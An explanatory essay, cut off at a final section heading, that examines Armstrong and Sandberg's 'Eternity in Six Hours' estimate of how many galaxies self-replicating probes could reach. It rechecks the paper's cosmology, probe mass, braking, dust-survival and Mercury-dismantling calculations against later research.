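# "Eternity in Six Hours": Armstrong and Sandberg's Estimate of the Galaxies Self-Replicating Probes Could Reach

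## The paper's argument and its count of reachable galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) estimates how many galaxies a civilisation could settle if it started from a single solar system and sent out spacecraft that copy themselves on arrival. The estimate is 116 million galaxies for craft launched at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion for craft launched at 99% of it. The six hours of the title are roughly how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for the most demanding of the paper's main launch plans. Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published the paper in *Acta Astronautica* (volume 89, pages 1–13), and a preprint of 12 March 2013 sets out the full calculation.

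"Eternity in Six Hours" addresses the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many places where intelligent life might arise and the absence of any sign of it. Most earlier work considered only the Milky Way, where even slow starships could settle the whole disk in 50 million to a billion years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether the paradox extends to other galaxies too. Their calculation of reachable galaxies also gives an estimate of the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle use.

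### Exploratory engineering

Nobody can build these machines today, so Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, an approach they take from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. This means working out what known physics would allow future engineers to build. They say that checking a design against physics is fairly simple, but that judging whether people could ever get as far as building it is "a far more subtle task".

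"Eternity in Six Hours" makes two working assumptions. The first is that humans can, in the long run, reproduce under their own control anything that happens in nature. Since bacteria and acorns copy themselves and brains think, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence count as plausible within the next few millennia. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. The size of a project is then no obstacle, provided there is time, energy and equipment that can make more equipment.

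The argument depends heavily on these assumptions, but they do not quite cover everything it needs. Nature has plenty of self-copying objects, but none is known to have lain inert in deep space for billions of years and then started working. Armstrong and Sandberg argue separately that a payload that can stay inert on the way to another star can probably stay inert on the much longer way to another galaxy. This is reasonable, but it extrapolates over a factor of many thousands in time. In the abstract of the journal version, which is slightly more guarded than the preprint's, they make feasibility depend on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation".

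### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. A small self-copying machine can cross the space between galaxies, stop, and build more of its kind from local material.
2. One star gives enough power to launch such machines at every galaxy within range.
3. The expansion of the universe still leaves a very large number of galaxies within range.
4. If humans could do this, so could others, and a civilisation in any of millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach the Milky Way.

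Armstrong and Sandberg conclude, partly from an argument about motives, that the absence of any sign of alien civilizations is harder to explain than it seems if one considers only the Milky Way.

The machine in premise 1 is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg call the self-copying payload that arrives the replicator, and it weighs 30 grams in their main model. They use "probe" for everything that leaves the launcher, including the braking rocket and its fuel, which can weigh tonnes in total. Dust will destroy some probes on the way, so each galaxy needs redundancy, the number of probes that must set out for at least one to be expected to survive. The power in premise 2 comes from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Building their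 swarm would use up the planet Mercury.

In older models of colonisation, settlers hopped from neighbour to neighbour and gathered resources at each stop. Armstrong and Sandberg instead use high fan-out, in which probes travel from one origin directly to all targets. Apart from the greater risk of collision, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one, because the probe drifts for longer between speeding up and slowing down.

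The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Armstrong and Sandberg describe their construction as a conjunction of designs, but reply that most of its parts have substitutes. Better shielding, for instance, could make up for a less refined rocket. Premise 3, by contrast, depends on the launch speed and on how the universe expands, and readers can check it with a spreadsheet.

### Why some visible galaxies are out of reach

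The space between galaxies is stretching, except where gravity holds a group or cluster together. Cosmologists track the stretching with the scale factor, *a*, which equals 1 today and was smaller in the past. They often use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion and is defined to equal the actual distance today. Two galaxies that move only with the expansion stay the same comoving distance apart.

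If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, light covers less comoving distance in each successive billion years, and the total it can ever cover approaches a finite limit. Nothing that leaves now, even light, can ever reach anything beyond this limit, which is called the reachability horizon. Gott, Jurić and colleagues put it at 4,740 million parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years, in *A Map of the Universe*, from which Armstrong and Sandberg took their cosmological inputs. With newer inputs, Ord (2021) gets 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe*, and he proposes the name "affectable universe" for the region inside the horizon.

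Astronomers can in principle see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light arriving now left those regions when they were far closer. The affectable universe has less than 5% of the volume of the observable one. Ord also points out that some galaxies receding faster than light are still reachable, contrary to a common belief. Recession passes the speed of light at about 14.4 billion light years, which is inside the affectable universe. A light signal can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance because the expansion carries the signal along too.

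The horizon closes in by about one light year each year. Ord estimates that this puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable total. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%.

### How far a coasting probe gets

A probe cannot reach as far as light, and the gap is larger than its lower speed alone would suggest. *Eternity in six hours* assumes that the launcher accelerates each probe once and that the probe then coasts unpowered until it brakes at the target. Drag is almost zero, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the microwave background radiation slows a probe by less than one part in ten billion over a billion years. But a coasting probe still loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. Each galaxy further out is already receding in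 the direction of travel, so the probe passes it more slowly than the one before.

The probe's momentum, measured relative to the galaxies it is passing, falls in proportion to 1/*a*, so it halves when the universe doubles in scale. At high speed, momentum is proportional to γ*v* instead of *v*, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) is the Lorentz factor. This factor is 1.15 at 50% of light speed and 7.1 at 99%. By the time the universe has doubled in scale, a probe launched at 50% of light speed has slowed to 28%, while one launched at 99% has slowed only to 96%.

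Now write *p* for γ*v*/*c* at launch and *x* for 1/*a*. Later in the flight the momentum is *px*, which corresponds to a speed of *px*/√(1 + *p*²*x*²) as a fraction of light speed. Turning that speed into comoving distance and adding up over all future time gives the reach:

D = (c/H₀) ∫₀¹ [px / √(1 + p²x²)] / √(Ωₘx³ + Ω_Λ) dx

H₀ is the present rate of expansion, and Ωₘ and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy in today's total density. Radiation is too scarce to affect the result. The variable *x* falls from 1 today to 0 in the infinite future.

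Armstrong and Sandberg solved the equivalent differential equations numerically, with H₀ = 71 kilometres per second per megaparsec, Ωₘ = 0.27 and Ω_Λ = 0.73, and this part of the calculation is sound. Then c/H₀ is 4,222 million parsecs, and the integral is 0.294, 0.552 and 0.969 at launch speeds of 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light. Multiplying c/H₀ by the integral gives 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs, exactly the distances they print. At the speed of light the integral is 1.123, which gives the same horizon that Gott and colleagues found.

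The distances are limits that a probe approaches but never quite reaches. When the universe has grown tenfold, about 36 billion years from now, a probe launched at 50% of light speed will have covered 99% of the distance to its limit, and one launched at 99% of light speed will have covered 96%.

### From distance to a number of galaxies

The count is the volume of the sphere multiplied by the average density of galaxies. An average works because the spheres are billions of light years in radius, and matter evens out on scales above roughly 300 million light years. To calculate the density, Armstrong and Sandberg cite Gott and colleagues for the number of "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, 1.7 × 10¹¹, and a book on extra dimensions for its volume, 1.3 × 10³¹ cubic parsecs. These figures give one galaxy per 76 cubic megaparsecs, which leads to counts about 10% lower than the published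 ones.

| Launch speed | Reach when coasting (billion parsecs) | Galaxies, as published | Galaxies, from the printed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 | 116 million | 104 million |
| 80% | 2.33 | 762 million | 693 million |
| 99% | 4.09 | 4.13 billion | 3.75 billion |

The mismatch probably comes from mixing sources. Gott and colleagues counted galaxies inside a smaller sphere, 14 billion parsecs in radius, using a mean separation of 4.1 megaparsecs between bright galaxies. That spacing gives one galaxy per 69 cubic megaparsecs, a density that reproduces all three published counts to within about 1%.

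The definition of a galaxy affects an estimate like this much more than a 10% error, which hardly matters. Gott and colleagues counted only galaxies brighter than a standard reference luminosity, about three quarters that of the Milky Way in blue light. This excludes dwarfs, which make up most galaxies. Ord counts 55 galaxies in the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way, but only the Milky Way and Andromeda would meet the brightness threshold. Counting dwarfs raises the total without adding any matter within reach. Ord remarks that any faint galaxies surveys may yet find would make the average galaxy less impressive.

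This explains much of the difference between Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion galaxies and the 20 billion that Ord gives for the affectable universe. Replacing a probe that coasts at 99% of the speed of light with light itself raises the first figure to about 6.4 billion, and Ord's newer cosmological inputs raise it to 7.8 billion. Ord also uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, a little over twice Armstrong and Sandberg's, because the two estimates differ in which galaxies they count. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap and raises the figure to about 17 billion, which Ord then rounds up to reflect the uncertainty.

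### Stopping on the way

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that probes coast after launch, which greatly reduces their range at moderate speeds. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers probes that stop at waypoints, use local resources and set off again at full speed. He reports a numerical integration by Armstrong in which a probe launched at 50% of light speed reaches 1.24 billion parsecs if it coasts, 2.31 billion if it stops every billion years, and 2.36 billion in the limit of constant re-acceleration. Re-acceleration can therefore nearly double the distance, which makes the reachable volume almost seven times as large. The gain in distance falls to about 60% at 80% of light speed and about 15% at 99%, because a very fast probe loses little speed until late in its flight.

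In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg argued against zig-zag routes because going straight takes less time. That is surely right over a few hundred million light years, but over billions a coasting probe slows so much that a re-accelerated one can overtake it. The stops need not be very frequent. A probe at half light speed covers about 150 million parsecs in a billion years, and Sandberg suggests waypoints around 100 million parsecs apart, the typical size of the voids between galaxies. Each stop adds risk because it requires another successful braking, another landing and another launcher, so premises 1 and 2 have to hold at each one.

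With enough stops, a probe that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed gets that same fraction of the way to the horizon. Olson (2022) adopts this rule in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* for a wave of settlement in which each newly settled galaxy launches craft at all its neighbours within some range. He justifies it with earlier simulations, in which the front of such a wave moved at a roughly constant speed. The reachable volume is then proportional to the cube of the speed. Ord uses the same rule when he estimates that probes travelling at 10% of light speed could reach a thousandth of the maximum amount of matter, and he says that this requires continuous thrust or repeated re-acceleration.

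The cube rule overstates how much a single launch can reach. At 99% of light speed, it gives 97% of the volume inside the horizon, but a coasting probe reaches about 64%. At 80% the figures are 51% and 12%, and at 50% they are 12.5% and 1.8%. Speed therefore matters even more for the high fan-out plan of 2013 than the cube rule implies. Going from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies reached by about 36, compared with eight under the cube rule.

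### If dark energy is not constant

All these numbers assume the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which dark energy (whatever drives the accelerating expansion) keeps the same density forever. Routine updates to the model's parameters change the results only modestly. Ord's inputs, with H₀ at about 68, Ωₘ at 0.308 and Ω_Λ at 0.692, lengthen the coasting distances to 1.32, 2.48 and 4.36 billion parsecs, which adds about a fifth to each count of galaxies. Olson uses nearly the same values and places the horizon at 16.6 billion light years.

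Physicists now question whether dark energy is constant. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument and used a known pattern in their spacing to measure the universe's expansion. ΛCDM fits these measurements well on their own. When the researchers add data from the cosmic microwave background, a model in which dark energy changes over time fits better than ΛCDM, at a significance of 3.1σ. Adding supernovae as well gives a significance between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. Chance alone would produce a 3.1σ result about once in 500 tries, and physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

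Evidence reported in 2026 is mixed on whether dark energy changes over time. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a new catalogue that again suggests it does. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) mentions a result from the same year that moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

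The horizon would be farther away if dark energy thinned out over time. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density never changes. For any steady value between −1 and −1/3 the density falls, but Ord explains that the expansion still keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Suppose *w* stays at −0.9, the edge of the 10% margin that Ord quoted in 2021. The term Ω_Λ in the reach integral then becomes Ω_Λ*x*^0.3, and with Armstrong and Sandberg's other inputs unchanged, the horizon moves out by 18%. The reach of a probe launched at half light speed grows by only 8%, because the probe does most of its travelling early, but that still adds about a quarter to its count of galaxies.

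The fit that Abdul Karim and colleagues favour has *w* above −1 today and rising. If *w* kept rising, it would eventually pass −1/3, the acceleration would end and the horizon would disappear. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports that the acceleration continues at present, but a horizon exists only if it lasts. Ord notes that without a horizon a civilisation could reach galaxies without limit. This is true of light and of probes that re-accelerate, but a coasting probe's reach integral stays finite even with no dark energy, because the probe's momentum keeps falling as the universe expands. The fit describes how dark energy has behaved in the past, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold for tens of billions of years.

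Some outcomes would lower the estimate. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms in a Big Rip. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) raises the remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. A collapse would limit the time available for travel, and the most distant galaxies, which take tens of billions of years to reach, would be the first ruled out.

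## The probe: payload, braking and dust

Premise 1 depends first on the mass of the replicator, because the braking rocket multiplies every gram of it.

### A 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg use two published designs as upper and lower bounds on the replicator's mass. The heavier is a fusion-powered, self-reproducing probe that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas described in 1980. Its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes, and the probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. The lighter is the Merkle–Freitas molecular assembler, which nobody knows how to build. Its mass would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, less than that of a bacterium.

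These bounds are 23 orders of magnitude apart, so Armstrong and Sandberg use living things to narrow the estimate. The smallest seeds weigh a millionth of a gram and grow into whole plants. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is "in essence a solar powered machine" that builds a factory for more acorns. Allowing for a harsher landing site, probably an asteroid, they settle on 30 grams, including the artificial intelligence and the manipulator arms. Memory takes up little of this. DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so under three grams could store all of humanity's data, as estimated in 2011.

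The acorn is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it depends on soil, water, air and a mild climate, and it builds only an oak. The replicator would start on bare rock in a vacuum and would eventually have to build a Dyson swarm and a launcher. Nothing in nature does that from one gram or from thirty, so the figure is a judgement about future engineering.

The argument does not depend on the 30-gram figure being accurate. For a given engine and speed, the braking rocket's mass is a fixed multiple of the payload's, so launch energy is proportional to the replicator's mass. Freitas's 500-tonne replicator is about 17 million times heavier and would lengthen the title's six hours to about 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the travel time. Some researchers propose lighter probes. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) cites earlier work that favours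 self-replicating probes between a micrometre and a fraction of a millimetre in size. Its own calculations start from a radius of 10 nanometres, though it acknowledges that probes this small could probably do only simple tasks.

### The braking rocket

The launcher stays at home, so the probe has to carry its own means of stopping. For a rocket near the speed of light, the ratio of the mass before braking (*m*₀) to the mass after it (*m*₁) is

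m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/Isp) artanh(v/c)]

Here *v* is the speed the probe must shed, and Isp, the specific impulse, is effectively the exhaust speed. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, is 0.55 at 50% of light speed, 1.10 at 80% and 2.65 at 99%. The exponent depends on exhaust speed, so a modest loss of engine performance can multiply the launch mass many times.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the exhaust speed, Isp, from η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the reaction turns into energy, using Isp/c = √(2η − η²). Fusing deuterium with tritium converts 0.375% of the mass. Splitting uranium-235 converts about 0.092%, and they assume the engine gets 90% of that. For antimatter, they take an exhaust speed of 0.58c from an earlier study of antimatter rockets. They then cut every η by 5%, because 5% of the rocket is structure rather than fuel.

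| Braking engine | Isp/c | Launch speed | Probe mass for 30 g delivered | Mass used in the paper | Mass needed if the universe doubles in scale on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 0.567 | 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Fusion | 0.0843 | 80% | 13.6 t | 15 t | 50 kg |
| Fission | 0.0397 | 50% | 31.1 t | 35 t | 39 kg |

The last column is calculated from the same equation and explained below. Each engine is paired with about the highest of the three speeds from which it can brake. A fission rocket that could stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed would outweigh Jupiter.

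Armstrong and Sandberg say their claim to conservative design is weakest for the fission engine. They note that current reactor designs could exceed 50% of the theoretical maximum burn. If the probe's engine reached exactly 50% instead of 90%, the exhaust speed would fall from 4.0% to 3.0% of the speed of light, and the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,500.

Published rocket designs do even worse. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, describes a fission engine with an exhaust speed of 0.017 of light speed. With that engine, a probe would have to weigh about two billion tonnes to stop a 30-gram payload from half light speed. With the design exhaust speed of Daedalus, the fusion starship that the British Interplanetary Society studied in the 1970s, which was 0.033, the probe would weigh about 500 tonnes. A newer fusion concept, the direct fusion drive,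 might reach 0.05, which would reduce the weight to under two tonnes, although Bailer-Jones adds that the drive still produces far too little power for its weight. The half-light-speed plan therefore does not depend on fission. The 80% plan is more vulnerable to low exhaust speeds, because its probe would weigh about nine billion tonnes even with the Daedalus exhaust speed.

The fuel must also stay usable for billions of years, a problem that Armstrong and Sandberg do not discuss. Tritium has a half-life of 12 years, so a fusion probe would arrive with none, but it decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium. Bailer-Jones explains that rocket designers prefer this reaction. Both products carry electric charge, so a magnetic nozzle can direct them, whereas fusing deuterium with tritium releases a neutron that magnets cannot steer.

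Uranium-235 would be harder to use because half of it decays in 704 million years. In that time, a probe launched at half the speed of light covers about 120 million parsecs, a tenth of its range, and about 99.9% of its target galaxies are farther away. A probe could carry uranium-238 or thorium-232, which decay much more slowly, and breed fissile fuel from them before braking, but this would require a more complicated engine than the one in the paper.

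### Braking without fuel

Armstrong and Sandberg's mass estimates leave out several effects that would ease these difficulties. The largest is cosmic expansion, which slows a coasting probe. Once the universe has doubled in scale, about 10 billion years from now, a probe launched at 50% of light speed will have slowed to 28%. Stopping from that speed takes a 39-kilogram probe, or about 450 kilograms with the poorer fission burn. By then the probe will have covered about 0.9 billion parsecs, and roughly three fifths of the galaxies within its reach lie beyond that distance. For nearer galaxies, the sender can launch the probe more slowly and wait longer. Fission efficiency is therefore a much weaker objection, and the decay of the fuel becomes the bigger worry.

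Armstrong and Sandberg also consider one-kilogram probes with no braking rocket, launched at 99% of light speed towards the most distant galaxies. This works for very few targets, because such a probe would still be moving at 57% of light speed after covering 96% of its maximum distance. Launching the probe more slowly, so that it arrives almost at rest, would make the trip take far longer.

The best-studied way to brake against gas at the destination is a magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire whose field reflects the charged particles ahead and gradually slows the craft. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated protons meeting such a loop and found that the current must exceed a threshold proportional to the craft's speed. In his example, a craft arriving at the nearest star at a tenth of light speed needs a loop 1,600 kilometres in radius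 and a total mass of 1,500 tonnes.

That is a poor result for a 30-gram payload, but the craft in the example has only about a third of a light year in which to stop. In Gros's formulas, the mass falls in proportion to the stopping distance and rises with the square of the speed. A stopping distance a thousand times longer would cut the mass from 1,500 tonnes to 1.5. At half the speed of light, the same distance would require about 38 tonnes, close to the mass of the fission probe, though the formulas ignore relativity and are only rough at that speed. Stopping over 370 light years at interstellar density would also take the probe through a galaxy's dust. In halo gas a hundred times thinner, the probe would need 37,000 light years to stop, and it could have that much room if it arrived from outside the galaxy.

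Magnetic sails brake less effectively as the craft slows, and *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) notes that reaching orbital speeds this way takes a long time. A small rocket or an electric sail would have to do the final braking. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots*, proposes that a craft bound for the Andromeda galaxy could slow down by swinging past a small black hole that orbits near the galaxy's centre. Tidal forces on a steel craft limit this method to about a tenth of light speed, so it suits much slower missions than those in the 2013 plan.

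### Dust between the galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive dust impacts of up to 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade, and repair the damage. A grain of mass *m* hits with energy *mc*²(γ − 1), so at 99% of light speed the heaviest grain a probe can survive is 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, a piece of rock about 10 micrometres across. At half light speed the limit is about 40 times heavier.

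If dangerous grains are scattered at random, the number of probes that must set out for one to be expected to arrive is

R = exp(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's frontal area and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. With an area of 1 square centimetre, 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ grains per cubic centimetre and the longest distance, Armstrong and Sandberg get R = 30.7 and round it up to 40 probes per galaxy. (The preprint gives this distance as 4.09 "megaParsecs", but the sum needs gigaparsecs. It also works only with a parsec rounded to 3.0 × 10¹⁸ centimetres, and the exact value gives 33.8.) At the two lower speeds R is below 2, and they send a pair.

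Armstrong and Sandberg write that 40 probes "guarantee" an arrival, which is too strong. If each probe has a 1 in 30.7 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 40 does is about 73%, and raising that to 99% would take about 140 probes. Most target galaxies are closer than the edge of the reachable sphere, however, and sending 40 probes to every galaxy in the sphere would reach about 91% of them.

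The formula also overstates the danger from dust, because it uses today's dust density for the whole flight. Existing grains spread out as the universe expands, so a probe launched now meets most of its dust early. Allowing for this cuts the exponent at the edge from about 3.5 to 1.3 and R to about 3.5, and 40 probes then come very close to meeting the guarantee after all. Galaxies may keep expelling new dust, which would offset some of this reduction.

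R grows exponentially with dust density and frontal area, so multiplying either by ten raises R at the edge to about 10¹⁵ by the published formula, or to about 300,000 with the thinning included. With ten times the dust, the published formula still gives one expected survivor from 40 probes out to roughly 0.4 billion parsecs. That is hundreds of times the size of the Local Group, and a sphere of that radius contains about five million galaxies. The formula therefore does not support Armstrong and Sandberg's statement that with this much dust "reaching outside the local group would become problematic". The extra dust has much less effect on the slower plans. At half light speed, it raises R at the edge from about 1.05 to 1.6.

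The density of intergalactic dust is poorly known. Armstrong and Sandberg take their figure from *A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust*, in which Petric, Telis and colleagues used the Chandra X-ray telescope to look for the halo that such dust would create around a distant quasar. They found no halo and concluded that grains about a micrometre in size make up less than two millionths of the universe's critical density, the average density at which space is flat. Armstrong and Sandberg cautiously treat this upper limit as the actual density. They are less cautious in extending it to grains of up to a centimetre, using a power law that astronomers devised for much finer dust inside the Milky Way. *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust* (2012) cites another upper limit, from the X-ray background, that is 35 to 75 times higher. The higher limit is not evidence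 of more dust, but neither limit is based on direct measurements of the grains that would destroy a probe.

### A very thin probe

All of these figures depend on the probe having a front of 1 square centimetre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that the probe can fold up that tightly while it coasts, not that a rocket could work at that width. At the density of water, the 5-kilogram antimatter probe would be a rod some 50 metres long. The 35-tonne fission probe would be a thread of solid uranium 18 kilometres long, and 15 tonnes of frozen deuterium would stretch to about 750 kilometres. With a front of 100 square centimetres, the uranium probe would still be 180 metres long, and R at the edge would rise to well over 100, or about 10 allowing for the thinning of the dust.

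But a heavy probe should withstand much more than a grenade, which partly offsets its extra width. In his 2018 report, Sandberg lets the survivable impact grow with the probe's mass, up to the energy that holds its atoms together, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. By that measure, 800 kilojoules would vaporise only 12 grams of diamond. He finds that braking usually limits heavy probes before dust does.

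He is less sure that large grains are rare. Standard models cut off the sizes of interstellar grains at around a quarter of a micrometre, but he points to newer work that suggests larger grains are more common than those models assume. More recent measurements allow for some larger grains, but not for any of the fatal size. *Large Interstellar Polarisation Survey. III* (2026) models grains of up to 3 micrometres in radius, with the mean of its largest class below 1 micrometre. At 99% of light speed, a grain with a 3-micrometre radius would hit with about 200 kilojoules, a quarter of the assumed limit. *The optical constants and grain sizes of interstellar dust measured directly* (2025), which uses the X-ray halo of a gamma-ray burst, tests a separate population of large grains alongside the usual power law. *A solar rotation signature in cosmic dust* (2024) says the masses of interstellar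 grains inside the solar system are still not accurately known.

### Erosion, gas and heat

Grains too small to destroy a probe still erode it. If intergalactic dust is as plentiful as Petric and colleagues allow, a probe flying at 99% of light speed to the edge of its range absorbs about 34 megajoules on each square centimetre of its front. That is enough to vaporise half a kilogram of diamond for each square centimetre. A 5-kilogram probe might just carry that much armour if it were as thin as the plan requires, but a front of one square metre would need about five tonnes. If the probe's telescopes, engines and repair equipment could not fold thin enough, it would need tonnes of shielding and correspondingly more energy to launch.

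Gas also damages a fast probe, acting as a high-energy beam of protons, Sandberg writes. In typical interstellar gas, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre at 87% of light speed and 150 kilowatts at 94%. The resulting temperature depends heavily on the probe's shape, because only the front absorbs the beam while the whole surface radiates heat. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre wide reaches the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, while a metre-long cylinder with a front of 1 square centimetre doesn't reach it until 96. The fastest probes in the 2013 plan have a Lorentz factor of 7.1.

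Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, agrees that gas barely slows a probe but concludes that no passive material could survive the heating. The paper's figures do not support that conclusion. Gangwar gives a heating rate of 116 kilowatts per square metre at 99% of light speed, which a surface can radiate away at about 1,200 kelvin. The paper's formula actually gives about 1.5 megawatts per square metre, but a surface can radiate that away at about 2,250 kelvin, well below the melting point of graphite. Gas between galaxies is more than a million times thinner, so the heating there is trivial.

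Damage from gas and dust accumulates during the flight. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a gram-sized craft flying to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. Gas could damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, though graphite did much better, and dust could erode about half a millimetre. A single 15-micrometre grain could destroy the craft, but under the standard size distribution the craft would practically never meet one. A probe crossing billions of parsecs at 99% of light speed would hit about 10²¹ protons per square centimetre, well over a thousand times as many as on the way to Alpha Centauri, and each proton would penetrate far deeper.

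Armstrong and Sandberg rely on a payload that lies inert for billions of years and a probe that repairs itself along the way, two requirements that are in tension. Repair needs power and working machinery throughout the flight, as does steering towards a galaxy whose position the senders knew only from light that left it long ago. Magnetic fields could deflect much of the gas between galaxies, since most of it is ionised, but they would also have to keep running. Machines that work for that long may also fail for reasons unrelated to dust. If nine in ten of the probes that survived the dust then failed to stop, land or start up, the senders would need about 160 probes per galaxy for 99% confidence that at least one would succeed at the edge, even with the more favourable R of 3.5.

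Nobody has tested dust shielding at the relevant speeds. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) notes that experimenters cannot accelerate whole grains to relativistic speeds, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) says there is no theory of such impacts either. Both suggest protecting the front of the craft with a layer of ice that it keeps refreezing. Bailer-Jones reports that even impacts at 5 to 10% of light speed are known only from simulations, which suggest that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains on a trip to a nearby star.

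### Getting out of the Milky Way

A probe may meet the worst dust of its journey at the start. Sandberg puts the density of interstellar dust at about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ kilograms per cubic metre, about 300 million times the upper limit for intergalactic dust. Suppose a probe leaves the Sun by the shortest route out of the galactic disk, through roughly 300 light years of dust at that density. At 99% of light speed, it would need about 15 kilograms of diamond per square centimetre of its front, which is 30 times as much as for the intergalactic flight and three times the mass of the whole antimatter probe. At half light speed, it would need less than half a kilogram per square centimetre.

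Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun "may be unfeasible", and suggest a few staging points thousands of parsecs outside the galaxy. The detour would add little time on a cosmic scale. But each staging point would need its own launcher and a star to power it, so launching the fastest probes would no longer depend on the Sun alone.

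## The power supply: taking Mercury apart and launching the probes

Premise 2 is that one star can power all the launches, whether they start near the Sun or from a staging point outside the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg would collect the power with a Dyson swarm built from Mercury's material and placed at about Mercury's distance from the Sun.

A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into covering it, each square metre would weigh 3.92 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call that ample and expect the collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. Mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, which would beam the power wherever it was needed.

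### The mining loop

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. The builders would start with almost none of that, so the plan relies on feedback. Power lifts material, the material becomes collectors, and the collectors send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The first power source is a solar array of one square kilometre on Mercury's surface.
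- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on mining, refining and losses.
- It takes five years to turn lifted material into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

One cycle of the loop can start with a single square metre of collector. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the collector delivers 3,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting material off the planet. Over five years, those 300 watts add up to 4.7 × 10¹⁰ joules. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so this is enough to lift about 5,300 kilograms. Half of that material becomes about 670 square metres of new collector.

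Each cycle therefore multiplies the collecting area by about 670. To cover the whole sphere, the area has to grow by a factor of 4.2 × 10¹⁶, which takes just under six cycles, or 29 years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A continuous version of the calculation, in which every load waits the full five years before producing power, gives about 36 years. The last loads still need processing after the planet is dismantled, so the complete swarm would be ready 36 to 41 years after the start.

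This timescale depends mainly on the processing delay. Because each cycle multiplies the area by hundreds, large changes in the other inputs add only a few cycles. With a tenth of the lifting power, the total rises from 29 years to 45, and a starting array a tenth as large adds less than two years. If processing took one year instead of five, the total would fall to about eight years, and if it took fifty, the total would be a little over two centuries. The five-year figure is a guess, but even two centuries is negligible next to a journey of billions of years.

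The loop covers only energy and assumes that the mines, refineries and launch tracks grow as fast as the power supply. In the last four years, they would have to lift well over a trillion tonnes a second. Sandberg has since said he would like to see this modelled in detail, particularly how many of each machine to build at each stage.

### Where the six hours come from

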